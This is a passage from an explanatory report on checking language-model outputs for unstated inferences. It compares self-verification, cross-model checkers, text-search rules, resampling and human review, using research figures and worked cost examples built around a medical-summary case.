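The first case assumes that the checker catches 80% of the claims *the model failed to flag*. A checker's published recall normally covers all unstated claims, flagged or not, and can be quite different from its recall on the unflagged ones.

If the checker would catch 240 of the 300 unstated claims when examining all of them, its overall recall is 80%, but the flag and the checker together could miss anywhere from 0 to 60 claims. They miss 60 if the 240 include all 180 claims that the model flagged, because the checker then catches only 60 of the other 120, as in the second column. In that case the flags add nothing to detection, since the checker alone would also miss 60. The flag and the checker together miss none if the 240 include all 120 unflagged claims.

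The flag and the check are *independent* if the checker is equally likely to miss an unstated claim whether or not the model flagged it. Multiplying their miss rates then gives the share of claims that both miss. The model misses 40% and the checker misses 20%, so both miss 8%, or 24 of 300. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which promotes a layered checking system for businesses, multiplies rates this way to describe how many errors escape. It acknowledges that a language model judge shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer, but argues that evidence-based checks break this connection. Such checks may well weaken it, but multiplying the rates would still give 24 missed claims if the real number were 60.

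Even a model and a completely unrelated checker are likely to catch and miss some of the same inferences, because some are harder to spot than others. Almost anyone can see that a lift to the doctor doesn't show where someone lives. A diagnosis that follows from three laboratory results is easier to mistake for something the notes recorded.

To measure the overlap directly, researchers need a single list of claims, with a flag, a checker's verdict and a trustworthy human label for each one. MirageBench, by Sun and colleagues, has self-audits and outside verdicts for the same responses, but the two don't cover matching lists of claims.

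A hospital could get a rough answer by having someone read a random sample of the claims that passed both tests. In the first case, 689 claims pass and 24 are unstated, so a sample of 200 should contain about 7 unflagged inferences. In the second case, it should contain about 17. The remaining claims don't need labels, and the sample measures the errors that reach readers.

### Errors that different models share

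Language models often make the same mistakes, so a second model is not an independent checker of the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this overlap in two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In the other, which covered 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

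Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing two weak models with two strong ones may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder for the second model to catch.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because the wrong options in a test are rarely equally tempting. Two people who had never met would also agree on more than a third of their mistakes. The results show that models' errors overlap, but not how much of the overlap comes from similar training and how much from the questions.

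*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how such overlap can weaken a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. A source check could instead send a claim to a person whenever any checker objects, which would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

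The benefit of another checker also depends on which one is already in use. In *C2-Faith* (2026), three models looked for faulty steps inserted into chains of reasoning, and all three caught the fault in 79.8% of the examples. Only GPT-4.1 missed the fault in 40 of the examples, and only o4-mini missed it in four others. Adding a second checker would therefore have helped much more with GPT-4.1 than with o4-mini.

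None of these tests involved a source record. A checker with the patient's notes can find that they don't mention diabetes, even if it would have made the same guess as the first model without them. Access to the notes should reduce shared errors about what they contain, but it does less to prevent shared errors in interpreting them. If both models treat a metformin prescription as proof of diabetes, they can read the notes correctly and still make the same mistake.

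### A model that checks its own answers

The easiest checker to set up is the model that wrote the output. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested five small open models on multiple-choice questions. After choosing an answer, each model judged whether it was correct, and the probability it gave to "True" served as its confidence. Phalod compared this score with one based on the probability of the words in the answer, averaged over the answer's length.

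On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, self-verification raised the AUROC of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the same model improved only from 0.593 to 0.667. TinyLlama, the smallest model, fell from 0.562 to 0.363, which means it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

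Adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's words, without averaging them, often did as well as self-verification and needs no second pass. For the Qwen model, this method had an AUROC of 0.742 on TruthfulQA, well above self-verification, though the two methods were sometimes scored on different answers because this one selected its own. On ARC-Challenge, its AUROC was 0.753, below that of self-verification.

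Phalod suggests that a model may detect shaky reasoning yet still accept a fluent falsehood, but warns that the two sets of questions differ in too many ways to prove this. If the suggestion is right, self-verification is poorly suited to catching plausible inferences. The model infers diabetes from an association that is usually correct, not through shaky reasoning, and that association will support the inference just as strongly when the model checks it.

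*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on questions about medical images. Six open models answered the questions and then judged their own answers in a fresh session. On average, they accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

The researchers also gave each of the six models the wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for some models accepting more answers than others, the odds that a model would accept an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the error was its own. At these ratios, a model that would accept 60% of another model's errors would accept between 78% and 93% of comparable errors of its own.

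Earlier research found that models acting as judges favour their own writing. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), this preference is hard to interpret because a model's own answer may be better, so researchers have used human preferences or labels from uninvolved models to separate bias from good judgement. Jin and colleagues avoid the problem by using only answers known to be wrong.

Hiding the first answer didn't help much. When a model solved the problem again without seeing its earlier attempt, it made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. A method called MirageCheck, which asks a narrower question, worked better. The model first identifies a visible difference that would separate its answer from an alternative. A fresh session then looks for that difference without knowing either answer, and another step decides which answer the observation supports. MirageCheck's rate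 of accepting wrong answers was 14.6 percentage points lower than that of the best method that relied on hiding the answer.

A checker could treat the diabetes claim the same way by asking a fresh session to copy every diagnosis recorded in the notes. The reply should be empty, whereas asking "does this patient have diabetes?" invites the model to repeat its original guess. The experiment used small models and questions about images, so the size of the benefit for text is uncertain.

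### A new session, another model or a simple rule

A fresh session removes the conversation that produced the output, including any earlier statement the model might mistake for part of the record. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether this makes a difference by having Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors.

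| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, output only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, output and original prompt | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the same session, but not clearly better than a single review (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the paper had claimed an advantage over a single review too. Song withdrew that claim after finding that the results of one run might have been edited and that the fresh session had ranked first in only one of the three runs.

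Even the best method missed nearly three quarters of the errors. The reviewers had no source record to compare with the text, so they had to recognise a wrong number from their own knowledge or from a contradiction elsewhere. The errors were also planted rather than made by the model, so the experiment can show what removing the conversation does, but not whether a fresh session repeats the original model's misreadings.

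There are still good reasons to give the same model the separate task of checking. *VeriHarness* (2026), a system for checking long pieces of work by AI agents, points out that a checker can concentrate on one claim, look up its source and compare several attempts that disagree. When it did the original work, the model had access to the same source but may never have looked for that fact.

Having a different model check the answers usually helps more than having a model check its own. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured the gain from a checker as the accuracy of the answers it accepted minus the first model's overall accuracy. If a model is right 70% of the time and 85% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 points. Models gained least from checking themselves and most from being checked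 by a model from another family, and the gain shrank as the two models' answers became more alike.

Newer models may gain little from self-checking partly because they already do it while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs but only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Checking helped most with mathematics and logic, where a proposed solution is often easier to test than to find. Comparing a claim with a short record has some of the same advantage.

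But a different model also has to be good enough at checking. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own answers, which favours an outside checker, but Claude Sonnet 4 labelled nearly everything correct, whoever had written it. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) also found that a second model doesn't always help. OLMo-7B's own uncertainty ranked its answers with an AUROC of 0.774, and a score from the much more accurate Mistral-7B raised this to 0.883. Qwen-7B was nearly as accurate as its checkers, and its own uncertainty (0.823) did better than any score from them (0.748 at best).

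A rule that uses no model can't share a model's assumptions. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) uses one to check legal citations that a model has extracted from court judgments. A program removes spaces, punctuation and capitalization from the citation and the judgment, looks for the citation in the judgment, and tries other matches if that fails. The paper notes that checking free-text fields would require a second language model, which might also hallucinate. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) similarly aligns passages that a model has extracted from criminal cases with the original wording, and reports that this eliminated invented text.

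Both tasks require copying, which suits a text search. Deciding whether "takes metformin" records a diagnosis does not.

The best mix of checks depends partly on the model that wrote the output. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) compares how a checker found false claims in memos by different AI agents. In Codex's memos, the checker found 74.6% of the errors it caught by matching claims against a store of official facts and 21.6% by looking up the source text. In Claude's memos, the shares were 37.1% and 62.9%. These shares cover only the errors the checker found, so they don't show how many it missed, but a check designed around Codex's errors would have been a poor fit for Claude's.

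### Two readings of one document

Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tries to make one model's errors differ by giving it two tasks. His system, ExtractConf, estimates whether a value extracted from a business document is correct. It uses one prompt, the *Hunter*, to request the value of each field in a form, and another, the *Mapper*, to have the model scan the document and list the values it finds.

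The Hunter and the Mapper tend to fail differently. The Hunter has a form to fill in, so it may invent a value when the document doesn't contain one. The Mapper has no form to fill in, but it may overlook something in small print. If only the Hunter gives a value, it may have invented that value to fill the form.

For the invented patient, the Hunter would receive "Diagnosis:" and might answer "type 2 diabetes". The Mapper would probably list metformin, the cane and the daughter. The difference between their answers would reveal the inference even if neither labeled it.

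ExtractConf feeds this disagreement into a 40-input classifier, along with other signals such as the model's word probabilities and scan quality. GPT-4o did both readings. The test set had 267 invoice fields, and the model got 26.6% of them wrong. The results below show how well the classifier ranked correct values above incorrect ones.

| Signals | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.692 |
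| Agreement among five repeated extractions | 0.744 |
| Agreement between Hunter and Mapper | 0.828 |
| Quality of the scanned text | 0.896 |
| Everything except the Mapper | 0.911 |
| Everything | 0.928 |

Most of the performance comes from knowing whether the scan is legible. Adding the Mapper raises the AUROC by 0.017, a small difference on 267 fields, although it also reduces Kumar's measure of the errors left after filtering by about a third. For typed patient notes, which have no blurred scan to detect, 0.828 is a better guide than 0.928 to what two readings might contribute, though it still comes from a classifier trained on invoices.

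Kumar also reports that sending the least certain 20% of fields to people would leave the other 80% with an accuracy of 99.1%. That can't be right if 26.6% of the fields are wrong. Even if every field sent to a person were wrong, the other 80% would still include the remaining errors, which make up 6.6% of all fields, and its accuracy would be about 92%. Reaching 99.1% would require people to review at least 26% of the fields, even with a perfect ranking.

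*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), which studies financial documents, found that resampling one model gave an AUROC of at most 0.74 because many errors were the same every time. Adding signals from the scan, the page layout and validation rules raised it to between 0.91 and 0.99, and agreement with a second model added a little more. Repeated extraction finds mistakes that vary between runs, but a plausible inference such as diabetes is likely to recur each time.

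### Errors that pass both tests

The flag and the check both rely on the record being correct, so both miss an outdated prescription in the notes. Records can contain many errors. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 60% of the labels are accurate in some widely used collections of insecure code. It distinguishes between an assertion that code is flawed and a demonstration of the flaw, such as a working attack. A medical equivalent would be to check the record itself, rather than the summary, by comparing the medication list with pharmacy records or asking the patient.

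The flag and the check also miss omissions, because both apply only to claims in the output. If the summary leaves out the cane, there is no claim to flag or check. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, counts contradictions and unsupported additions as failures of faithfulness, but not omissions or refusals, so an empty summary would count as fully faithful. Finding omissions requires a second check of whether the summary includes the important facts in the record, and someone has to decide which facts those are.

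Other claims never reach the checker because the extraction step misses them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined the AI-written answers at the top of Google's search results. In a sample of 1,379 extracted claims, only 24 were wrong, but the extraction had missed 273 facts and captured about 83% of the total. The checker had to separate literal support from support by inference, yet it agreed with people on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts and was too generous on the other two.

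In the worked example, losing claims at this rate would raise the number of undetected inferences from 24 to 40. Of the 120 unflagged inferences, about 100 would reach the checker, which would catch 80. A checker's recall should therefore be measured on the original text and not only on the list of claims it receives.

### Cost and human review

Checking a claim with a language model is cheap, but the cost depends on how many times the model reads the record. Suppose a record has 5,000 tokens, its summary makes 20 claims, and a model costs $2 per million input tokens (again, these figures are invented). If the checker reads the whole record for each claim, it costs one cent per claim. Checking all 20 claims in one reading costs about a twentieth of a cent per claim, plus a little for the claims and the reply. ExtractConf needs two readings per document, regardless of the number of fields.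 A text search costs almost nothing.

Human review costs far more than the model's checks. If a reviewer takes two minutes per warning and earns $60 an hour, each warning costs $2 to review. In the first case above, the model's checks of 820 claims cost $8.20, while reviewing its 131 warnings costs $262, or $2.73 for every inference caught. When only 50 claims are unstated, the review costs about $127 and finds 16 inferences, at almost $8 each. A more expensive checker that halved the false alarms would easily pay for itself in saved review time.

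Human reviewers also miss claims. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks claims in scientific papers, and compares the system's list of checkable claims with lists made by people. Individual participants found an average of 68.3% of the claims in the combined list, and the system found 88.1%. Both figures are probably too high, because the combined list leaves out any claim that both the participants and the system missed. The results suggest that it is better to use people to judge claims than to find them.

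Judging can also be difficult. In *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), a study of how AI memories preserve uncertainty, a person and a model disagreed about 7 of 50 stored memories. One of the seven recorded the claim that a manufacturer was preparing a recall as "2024 recall rumored". The paper prints all seven cases alongside a simple count of shared words, so readers can judge for themselves.

Nong and colleagues were more thorough in their own survey of 111 papers. They required a word-for-word quotation for every positive rating. An initial screening flagged conflicts in 31 of the records, and three team members independently settled each one. The three agreed 96% of the time on average, but Nong and colleagues point out that this figure covers only the flagged questions. The team then checked those 31 records field by field, as they had the other 80.

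These studies don't measure how carefully people read warnings when most of them are false, as in the third case above. A hospital could find out by adding a few known errors to the reviewers' list and counting how many they catch. If reviewers catch 90%, they will correct about 86 of the 96 inferences that the checker found in the first case, and the number that reach the reader will rise from 24 to about 34.
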